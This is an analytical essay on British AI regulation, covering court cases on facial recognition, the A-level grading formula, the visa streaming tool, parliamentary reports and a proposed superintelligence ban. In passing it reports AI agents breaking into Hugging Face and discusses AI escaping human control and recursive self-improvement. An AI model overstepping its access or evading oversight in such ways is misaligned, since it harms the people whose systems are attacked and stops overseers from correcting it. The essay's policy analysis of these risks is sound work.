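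On 21 December 2017 the police parked a van in a Cardiff shopping street, with more than 900 people on its watchlists. The Court of Appeal recorded ten possible matches that day, two of them wrong, and two arrests. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, said that he had passed within ten feet of the van and had seen no warning. He sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty, lost in 2019, and won on appeal on 11 August 2020. The judges found against the police on three points:

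- *Privacy.* The police had no clear guidance on where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. That left officers too much discretion under the European Convention on Human Rights.
- *Data protection.* The force had written its impact assessment on the assumption that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy, so the assessment was deficient.
- *Equality.* The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

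The ruling on equality applies well beyond cameras. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies have to think about discrimination before they adopt a policy. This is a duty about process, not outcome, but the judges thought it no less important for that. As Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, reports, they reasoned that good processes tend to produce better decisions and help to make authorities accountable. They found no clear evidence that the software was in fact biased. The police had broken the law by not checking. (The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons, which the judges did not accept as an excuse.)

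Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm for discrimination. A passer-by in Cardiff had no access to the software, so if the testing had been left to him, it would not have been done. Maxwell and Tomlinson welcome the judgment as guidance on what public bodies must do to find discrimination themselves.

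Police kept using live facial recognition after the Bridges ruling. The judges had rejected Bridges's argument that it was disproportionate, because they thought its benefits were potentially great and its effect on him minor. Police forces rewrote their policies, and in 2024 they scanned about 4.7 million faces. In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published tests of a different system, which police use to search stored photographs. At one setting, the rate of false matches was 5.5% for Black people, 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Despite the duty to check for bias, a national police system evidently had a large racial bias.

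### A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that decide most English university places. The government cancelled them in 2020 because of Covid-19, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them. It asked teachers to propose a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject from best to worst. For larger classes it then set the teachers' grades aside and used only the ranking, together with a formula for how many pupils should get each grade. In simplified form:

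share of pupils who get a grade = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade in that subject. *q* is the share of this year's pupils expected to get it, based on their exam results at 16, and *p* is the equivalent share for the recent pupils. *r* is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

Suppose that 20% of a school's recent pupils got an A in history, though their earlier results had suggested 22%. This year's pupils look slightly stronger, with earlier results that suggest 25%, and Ofqual has everybody's records. The formula gives 20 + (25 − 22) = 23%. In a class of 30, that is about seven As, which go to the pupils ranked next after any who got an A*.

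If nobody at a school has got an A* in history for three years, and this year's pupils look no stronger than the previous ones, the formula gives the school 0% A*s, and its best historian can't get one however good she is. Schools like that are more often in poor areas. Private schools have more small classes, and for classes of five or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. The proportion of A and A* grades at private schools rose by 4.7 percentage points on the year before, against 2 points at state comprehensives.

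When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades in England were lower than the teachers had proposed. Pupils demonstrated outside the education ministry. Four days later ministers and Ofqual gave in and let everyone have the teacher's grade if it was higher. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", but the formula had kept grades in line with earlier years, as ministers had asked Ofqual to do. Once the teachers' grades counted, the share of A and A* grades rose to 38%, from about 25% in 2019.

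The case also shows a limit of British equality law. The Equality Act protects people from discrimination based on race, sex, disability and several other characteristics, but not social class. The pupils won because hundreds of thousands of families got the same letter in the same week. A biased recruitment tool rejects people one at a time, so they never meet and can't challenge it together.

### Visa applications

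The Home Office gave up its own system for rating visa applications before a court could rule on it. According to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020), the department had used software since at least 2015 to rate every application red, amber or green. Caseworkers spent more time on red applications and had to justify approving them to a more senior officer. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that officials approved about 99.5% of green applications and 48.59% of red ones.

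Nationality was one of the factors. The Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities, and anyone from a country on it automatically got a red rating. A country could be listed for a high number of "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as visa overstays.

That made a feedback loop possible. If 1,000 equally honest people applied from each of two countries, and only the first country was on the list, officials who followed the ratings would refuse about 514 applicants from the first country and 5 from the second. The 514 refusals would then count as evidence that the first country belonged on the list.

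The gap in approval rates doesn't prove discrimination by itself, because the software may have been partly right about which applications were weak. But the Home Office couldn't easily have known whether it was, because refusals fed back into the ratings. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, sued on the grounds that the tool was discriminatory and irrational. They could cite a 2017 warning from the official borders inspector that it had become a "de facto decision-making tool".

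The Home Office denied discrimination but stopped using its visa algorithm on 7 August. It said it would sort applications without regard to nationality while it designed a replacement. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* quotes Foxglove's founder, Cori Crider, who called the old process "speedy boarding for white people".

### The bias review and the register of algorithms

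The CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, published in November 2020, covered policing, local government, finance and recruitment. The CDEI noted that human decisions are biased too, and that a well-designed system could make some of them fairer. But many organisations didn't collect data on race or disability, often because they were cautious about privacy law, so they couldn't tell whether their systems treated people worse on those grounds. The CDEI saw no need for a new regulator or a new law on algorithmic bias. Its main recommendation was to require public bodies to publish information about any algorithm with a significant influence on important decisions about individuals.

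Ministers adopted a weaker version. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard of November 2021 is a template for describing a tool to the public, including why an organisation uses it, what data goes in, how staff check the results and what could go wrong. It was voluntary at first. The government made it mandatory for its own departments in February 2024, but did so without a statute and set no penalty for departments that publish nothing.

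Compliance has been poor. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, surveyed government bodies in 2023, and 32 of the 87 that replied were using AI, in 74 different ways. In November 2024 *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since the standard became mandatory. A batch of records followed in December, but MPs on the Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025. The 74 uses and 33 records aren't strictly comparable, because the standard covers only tools that significantly affect decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Even so, departments had plainly left many tools off the register, though it has grown since then.

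The Department for Work and Pensions used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit. An internal analysis found that the model picked out people unequally by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis became public in December 2024 because a charity, the Public Law Project, had obtained it under freedom-of-information law. The department said that a person always took the final decision and that it still considered the system reasonable. There is no sign of harm on the scale of the Dutch benefits scandal, but that scandal happened even though a human official stood between parents and the risk score.

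### The human rights committee's inquiry

In July 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, began to examine whether British law could protect people's rights from AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten public hearings with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, came out on 14 September 2026. The committee is cross-party, with three Conservatives among its twelve members. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has also proposed a bill on superintelligence.

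Members concentrated on three rights. They concluded that the risks to *equality* are worst for groups that already face discrimination, citing software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. They found *privacy* under serious threat, partly from cameras that identify people in public without their consent. They thought the right to an *effective remedy* was in danger because people often don't know that AI was involved in a decision about them, and can't find out why it produced its result.

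The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) blamed much of the human rights risk from AI on the design of British law. The laws that could apply to AI mostly do so when somebody uses it, so responsibility falls on the council or employer that bought a system rather than the company that designed it. EU negotiators had heard a similar argument about small companies and foundation models in 2023. No British regulator can test an AI system before release or block its release. The committee noted that the AI Security Institute, too, depends on companies' cooperation.

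The committee therefore wanted a dedicated AI Bill and a single independent regulator with power to punish companies. Obligations would grow with the risk, so that an app for planning parties would face very few. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations, and notes that the committee saw the EU's AI Act as a possible "useful point of departure" for the duties of developers. Some of its proposals go further than the Act:

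| Subject | Joint Committee on Human Rights | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software that infers emotions | Ban | Ban at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses |
| Subliminal techniques | Ban | Ban where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm |
| Very powerful AI that could escape human control | Ban on developing or providing it | No ban, but duties to assess and reduce the risk |
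| High-risk systems | Approval before anyone provides or uses them | Providers mostly assess their own systems |
| Supervision | One statutory regulator | National authorities, and the AI Office for general-purpose models |

The committee left the details of the bans to a public consultation, so the bans may look broader than they would be in law. The EU had to settle such details. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the EU's ban on emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban probably wouldn't apply to a company that guessed its workers' moods from their emails.

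The most surprising proposal is the ban on very powerful AI. The committee cited "very serious human rights risks" and named both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Its members had been thinking about this from early on. *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (Alton, 2025) records that Lord Alton, who chaired many of the hearings, quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats at one session.

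So the most ambitious official British proposal on AI and rights borrows from the EU and is stricter in places. The committee spent a year on privacy and discrimination, which suggests that British politicians care about more than catastrophe. But a select committee can't make law, while nearly everything in the table's last column is already EU law, even if some of it doesn't apply yet.

### The government's reply

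The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reports the government's first response, given on the day of publication. A spokesperson said that AI created opportunities and risks, and that Britain had "the best-resourced security institute in the world", which would help develop the standards needed to keep people safe.

This is an odd answer to a report about discrimination, privacy and remedies, because ministers had removed bias from that institute's remit nineteen months earlier. They were due to reply formally to the committee within two months, but missed the 14 November deadline.

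### Bias leaves the institute's remit

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on the most serious dangers rather than on bias or freedom of speech. These dangers included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle argued that people would trust and adopt AI, and the economy would grow, only if the state protected them from those who would use AI as a weapon.

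He also said that the institute's work would not change. That was mostly true, because bias had never been a large part of it, though an early account of AISI's work discussed biased results from language and image models. AISI still studies some effects on society, such as whether chatbots can change people's political views. But Sunak had given the institute a remit that ran from bias to loss of control, and ministers dropped the promise to cover bias. After February 2025, no British body had the job of testing frontier models for discrimination.

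The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had criticised the narrow agenda at Bletchley, was deeply concerned that ministers had explicitly excluded bias, and warned that a range of harms could go unaddressed. Three days before the announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, at a summit where the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, complained about "ideological bias" in AI. The timing led critics to suspect that ministers had chosen their words to please Washington. Nobody has proved it, but a wish to specialise wouldn't explain why the announcement mentioned freedom of speech, on which the government's own AI institute had done little or no work.

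There is a decent case for specialising. Few staff can judge whether a model helps somebody make a nerve agent, and those who can have no special knowledge of how employers choose between job applicants. The EU's drafters removed discrimination from their main list of frontier risks a month later, for a related reason. But the case depends on another body having the powers and money to deal with bias.

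### Equality and data protection law as a substitute

Ministers have long answered such criticism by pointing to existing laws, which do offer protection. Under the Equality Act, a lender discriminates indirectly if its model puts Black applicants, for example, at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can show that the model is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Nobody has to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. The Act covers private companies as well as the state, and applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

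These rights can be hard to use. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app in 2021 after repeated checks in which software compared his selfies with his profile photo. He brought a discrimination claim, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission and a trade union helped to fund. Uber settled in 2024, before a full hearing, so there is no ruling for other couriers to rely on. Manjang knew that software had checked his face, but a job applicant whom software ranks low usually doesn't know it was used, and so has no reason to go to a lawyer.

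The equality commission can't do this for everybody. For much of the past decade it has had a budget of about £17 million a year for all its work, of which AI is a small part. In October 2023, a few weeks before Bletchley, the government offered companies and researchers up to £400,000 for new ways to reduce bias in AI. AISI's £100 million was 250 times as much. That comparison leaves out what regulators spend on discrimination from their ordinary budgets, but no plausible estimate of that spending would close the gap.

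Parliament has also loosened data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make many more decisions wholly by machine, as long as they tell people, let them contest the decision and offer a human review. The stricter rule inherited from the EU still applies to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Supporters argue that the new safeguards are what people need in practice. The human rights committee wanted tighter rules, and pointed out that having a human in the process doesn't by itself make human involvement meaningful.

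The existing laws therefore offer partial protection. They worked for Ed Bridges and for visa applicants because a well-organised charity found the system, had a public body to sue and could pay for lawyers. They do less for people who never learn that software affected what happened to them.

### Who makes the case for rights in Britain

Liberty supported Bridges, Foxglove and an immigrants' charity challenged the visa tool, and the Public Law Project uncovered the benefits analysis. Most of the other scrutiny came from judges, a regulator and a parliamentary committee. A month before the committee reported, the Open Rights Group published *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), which sets out a human-rights approach to AI in government. In a Lords debate that June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative peer Chris Holmes called for an AI law covering all sectors and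 attacked his opponents' "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach".

Ministers usually start with concerns other than bias and human rights. The action plan that Starmer's government adopted in January 2025 was about computing power, data and the spread of AI. It made "no mention of human rights", according to a complaint in evidence published by the UK Parliament. The same month, ministers agreed that AI needed its own law, but only for the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Officials said the planned law was about "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would have left out the software that sorts visa or job applications.

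Carlo, a witness to the human rights committee, described the government's outlook as "very optimistic and commercial-focused", according to Computer Weekly. Other witnesses warned that Britain could become a "dumping ground" for AI that other countries had banned (Hersey (2025), in *UK risks being AI tech ‘dumping ground’ without regulation, lawmakers warned*). This warning comes from British campaigners, who worry that Britain is falling behind the EU on rights.

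Ministers do pay attention to rights. They created the CDEI and the transparency standard, and in 2024 they signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, though they haven't ratified it. Macron, Merz and von der Leyen have shown the same enthusiasm for growth as British ministers. The difference is that rights campaigners in the EU can defend protections against biased systems that are already in the AI Act, while those in Britain are still asking for an AI law.

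## British proposals of 2026 for frontier AI law

In 2026, rights campaigners in Britain called for an AI law, as did a growing number of MPs and peers who wanted to stop companies from building superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel belonged to both groups. On 8 September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Six days later, as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, he published its report on privacy, equality and remedies, which also proposed a ban on very powerful AI. Under the claimed split, the bill would count as typically British and most of the report as typically continental.

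### What the bill would prohibit

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger a system poses rather than by its intelligence. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would therefore allow a program that could prove any theorem but do nothing else, though it might ban a much less intelligent one that could reliably outwit the police.

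There are three main offences:

- *Developing superintelligence*, either on purpose or with reckless disregard for the risk. It is no defence that the developer meant to do good or was following a voluntary code.
- *Deploying or operating it.*
- *Automating AI research*, which means deliberately trying to get AI systems to do much of the work of building better ones without a person approving each stage.

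An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same maximum as under the Online Safety Act. If it carried on, it could also be fined up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day. For a company with a turnover of £100 billion a year, the maximum would be £10 billion, then nearly £14 million a day.

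The bill also covers earlier steps towards superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four dangerous skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or similar technology. A skill would count only if the AI could use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering the training data. The largest suppliers of computing power would keep a register of their customers. Inspectors could test a company's models on its premises, and a minister could order the company to stop work for six months at a time, even if it had broken no law.

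Much of this would affect work that companies are already doing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the first of the four skills already exists. It would also probably be a crime under the bill for a London laboratory to let a model choose and run experiments to improve its successor while staff look only at the final result. It probably wouldn't be a crime if staff approved the plan before each important stage.

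The bill would apply only to activities in Britain, including those where a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens there. In practice, it would mostly affect Google DeepMind, which could move the work abroad. The bill would therefore also require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to host or co-host a ministerial meeting about it twice a year.

Rights appear only at the edges of the draft. Persuading people to say or do something that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression would not count as manipulation, and inspectors couldn't enter private homes. The draft doesn't mention discrimination. (It also has some loose ends. The clause that punishes a failure to take precautions refers to the wrong subsection.)

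### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

The Ten Minute Rule lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law, and Sobel used his speech to talk about sovereignty. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him as calling superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He told MPs that "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the EU. The following week, his committee gave human rights as its reason for a similar ban. Sobel seems to have had one fear and described it in the terms that suited each occasion, which is a reason not to read too much into how a politician frames AI.

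The Commons timetable for that afternoon lists a ministerial statement on online safety immediately before Sobel's motion (UK Parliament, 2026).

ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote Sobel's bill and published the text the day before he introduced it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). He had worked with the group before. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal of his and quotes his remark to *The Telegraph* that uncontrolled superintelligence could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article aimed at Burnham's new government, similarly argues that Britain must prepare for the possibility that even the creators of the most advanced AI can't reliably control it.

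Peers had held two debates on the subject that January. In the first, one peer asked ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" and feared that they might have only about five years to do it (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)). Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, thanked ControlAI for its support and asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026)).

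On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to ask him to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, who once led Northern Ireland's government, also signed.

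ControlAI also published the letter, so these numbers may partly reflect one group's skill at lobbying, and a similar group in Paris or Berlin might do equally well. But former ministers get many requests to sign letters, and it is hard to imagine 15 of them signing this one in 2022.

### The government's refusal

The government turned the bill down on the day Sobel introduced it. Ministers said a ban wasn't the "right approach", but that they were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

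Without government support, the bill had little chance. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November, but no news outlet seems to have reported a debate that day. The bill was probably blocked without debate, as such bills usually are. The Commons considers them on a few Fridays a year and rarely gets beyond the first one or two on the list. When time runs out, a clerk reads out the titles of the rest, and a single MP can block each one for the day by calling "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) records MPs blocking bills on inflation targets, the rule of law, the EU withdrawal agreement and the climate in quick succession. Each bill got a new date. Sobel's bill had not become law by early December.

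A bill can put pressure on ministers even if it is never debated, and ministers were already under pressure from others. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the attack on Hugging Face. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asks whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. In 2024 Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, concedes that the case for that promise relied heavily on what AI might do in the future, but argues that those concerns are no longer hypothetical.

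### The claim that copyright law already bans superintelligence

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. His reasons were that Britain lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual kind. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

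The copyright argument is roughly that training a frontier model means copying an enormous amount of text, most of it copyrighted, and that British law has no general exception allowing companies to do this for commercial training. On this argument, nobody can lawfully train such a model in Britain, and superintelligence, if it comes, will presumably start as such a model.

Breese quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A company may train on material that it owns or has a licence to use, though licensing so much text is difficult and expensive. If it copies without permission, the owners can sue, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest thing to a test case, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for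 training an image generator on its photographs. Getty dropped that part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

The lawyers are much more convincing here. Copyright protects the people who wrote the text, and a developer who pays them has satisfied the law, however dangerous the model is. The Getty case also suggests that a company can avoid the problem by training elsewhere. Narayan's point about data centres is stronger for now, but the government plans to build more of them.

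### Ten gaps in British law

The Commons committee on business and science took a different view of whether existing law was enough. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, is the work of seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats under the Labour MP Liam Byrne. They found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and they identified ten gaps:

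| Gap | What Britain lacks |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | A definition of the harms that matter and of how much risk is too much |
| Access | A legal power to examine a model |
| Verification | Independent checks on companies' claims about safety |
| Internal use | Sufficient controls on training, containment and use inside a company before release |
| Evidence | Proof of safety before a model comes out |
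| Incidents | A duty to report them |
| Power to stop | A way to restrict or halt a model |
| Irreversible release | Sufficient safeguards for releases that nobody can undo |
| Liability and redress | Adequate ways to hold somebody responsible and compensate victims |
| Whistleblowers | Sufficient protection for staff who report dangers |

Most of these gaps concern frontier risk. The list includes internal use because of the summer's attacks, which began while models were still in testing. Irreversible release matters most for open-weight models, because a company can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. EU law already gives the AI Office powers over access, incident reports and recalls, so British MPs were partly asking for what companies already face in the EU.

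The gap on access is the most pressing for AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But they warn that its way of working has been under threat because it depends on the laboratories' goodwill. The committee also said that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

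For a rights lawyer, the most obvious gap in the proposals is liability and redress. English law already covers some cases. According to Pinsent Masons, a legal taskforce found that an employer might be liable for harm caused by its employees' use of AI, as might a doctor who uses it without reasonable care. But these rules mostly apply to whoever used the system, the same weakness that Sobel's committee had found in discrimination law.

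### Five approaches in one report

Byrne's committee thought that closing the ten gaps one by one would not be enough. Its members proposed five approaches that the government might need to combine:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to do harm
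- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

They argued that each approach has limits on its own. Suppose a foreign company releases an open-weight model, and a hacker uses it to break into a hospital's systems and steal patients' records. Criminal law can punish the hacker if the police find him. A duty to prevent harm might have made the company test for this misuse before release. Neither does much for a patient whose diagnosis is now on the internet. That patient needs a right to a remedy. Since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, a British duty may also be hard to enforce without an agreement between governments.

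A report by MPs that is mainly about business lists a duty to prevent catastrophe and a set of individual rights as parts of one strategy. This directly combines the "British" and "continental" framings.

The chapter on digital rights is two pages long, while the chapter on the ten gaps is fourteen pages long and mostly about the most capable models. The duty to prevent harm and the international convention also get two pages each, so digital rights get as much space as the other long-term ideas. The committee described the report as the first in a series and immediately asked for evidence on a convention in 2027, but it announced no similar call on digital rights.

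Many of the reasons Byrne's committee gave were economic, as the report's title suggests. The report opens with an estimate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that this won't happen unless people trust AI. Sobel's committee had come to frontier AI through its work on human rights and Byrne's through its work on growth, the jobs Parliament had given them, yet both asked for binding rules on developers. That fits the view that institutions shape how people talk about AI at least as much as nationality does.

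### AISI's letter

On 29 November, AISI's director and its director of research, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter, which he had them publish the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. If AI came to do this work with no people involved, they wrote, the result would be recursive self-improvement.

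Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their main conclusion, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they were highly uncertain about this, but wrote more firmly that "there is no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Their last point has the most direct bearing on the law. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was already under way. In 2023 Sunak had wanted to understand the technology before legislating. If the AISI directors are right, a government that waits until it understands may find that it has waited too long. (One could object that the same reasoning would justify acting on almost any frightening possibility. It is more persuasive here because companies have already begun to automate the work.)

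The letter carries more authority than a campaign group's warning because the institute that sent it can test the models before their public release. It also reflects which AI risks the British state had prioritised. Ministers had narrowed the institute's remit to security, and it wrote to the prime minister about loss of control, but Britain had no institute of similar standing to write to him about discrimination.

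### Burnham's four principles

Burnham read from the letter on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He called for "a new conversation about AI" and set out four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records:

- *Control.* AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- *Transparency.* Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
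- *Independent verification.* Outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that some of them might work inside the laboratories.
- *AI for good.* Governments and developers seek the greatest benefit from AI and keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he admitted the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, but gave an assurance that it was not "all doom".

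Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report. The first three do, but the principles leave out the report's proposals on rights and redress. The official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), doesn't mention discrimination, privacy or human rights, even under "AI for good".

Burnham's example was a cyberattack that had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The same department's fraud model had picked out some groups more than others. Both problems affect people who depend on benefits, but the prime minister was there to talk about the attack.

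Burnham backed his warning with another £500 million in the November budget for purposes including testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. His office did not say how much would go to testing. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

Burnham promised to pass a bill on cyber security but did not announce a law on frontier AI. The bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would put duties on the organisations that attackers target and on the data centres and IT firms that serve them, but the announcement describes no duty on the companies that build frontier models. Burnham asked those companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. Byrne wondered whether they would cooperate, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's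 evidence about how the company keeps AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories were worried too, and that some had told him governments needed to step in.

An international agreement will be harder. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to secure guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Neither government signed the Paris Call in November. France, Germany, Italy and the EU are also G20 members, so Burnham will need their agreement for a compact on human control. After the Paris Call and von der Leyen's speech, they may be easier to persuade than the United States.

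### The nearest continental equivalents

By the end of 2026, other European leaders had voiced concerns about AI similar to Burnham's. Von der Leyen had warned about self-improving models ten weeks before he did, and Macron had spoken of risks to collective security earlier in November. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, wanted faster international rules. The difference between Britain and its neighbours is clearer among ordinary members of parliament.

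The Dutch MP Laurens Dassen is probably the closest match for Sobel, since he also worries about both discrimination and loss of control and wants a treaty. But he made his case in a policy paper, and had neither a bill to ban superintelligence nor 70 colleagues behind him. Breese mentions proposals for superintelligence laws in the EU, Britain and the United States, though none seems to have reached a continental parliament as a bill. The nearest parallel is in the United States, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in September, along with a pause in the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

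The resolution of 12 November, which called for an international agreement on AI, won the votes of 405 of the European Parliament's 720 members. The letter to Burnham had the support of about one in twenty of the roughly 1,450 members of Britain's two Houses. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because an MEP could vote for the resolution for its passages on fundamental rights, while the British signatories were endorsing a ban on superintelligence and little else.

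On present evidence, Britain has more legislators who openly fear superintelligence than any country in continental Europe. This may be partly because members of the House of Lords never face an election and often have time for causes that win no votes. It is also partly due to ControlAI's work. Neither explanation makes the legislators' concern less real, and their number is some of the better evidence for the British half of the claimed split.

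It is much weaker evidence that these legislators neglect rights, since the best known of them chairs the human rights committee. They also have not changed the law. In the same three months, the government rejected the ban, missed its deadline to answer the human rights committee and proposed four principles internationally without a bill to enforce them at home.

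## Whether risk and rights are opposed framings

In September 2026 Alex Sobel twice proposed a ban on very powerful AI, first on grounds of national security and then on grounds of human rights. The claim that Britain and continental Europe are split rests on the assumption that these are rival ways of thinking, so that a government that puts preventing catastrophe first must put rights second. If they aren't rivals, a country's fear of catastrophe is weak evidence of how much it cares about rights.

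### Rights as tools for managing risk

Two law scholars at Emory University in Atlanta have made the most direct attack on the idea that rights drive the EU's approach. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, an article that has also circulated as *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that EU law on AI is really about managing risk, and that rights are one of its tools. They reach this conclusion in five steps:

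1. Most scholars believe that rights drive the EU's rules. Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023) is the best-known example. The belief implies that any country that values rights should copy the EU.
2. Laws on new technology are usually practical responses to the circumstances of their time, and only rarely expressions of pure principle.
3. Europe's circumstances have taught its governments to fear imbalance. Since the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, European states have tried to stop any one of them from dominating the others. EU limits on government deficits continue the habit.
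4. Rights had a practical origin too. Writers claimed natural rights against oppressive rulers during the French Wars of Religion, and rights later helped divided societies to keep the peace.
5. AI could upset the balance again, for example if one state monopolised it. The EU therefore has a reason to base its AI rules on shared rights, whatever its leaders think of rights for their own sake.

They then compare European and American rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation. They conclude that the European rules serve stability and the American ones serve markets, and they don't claim that the American approach is better.

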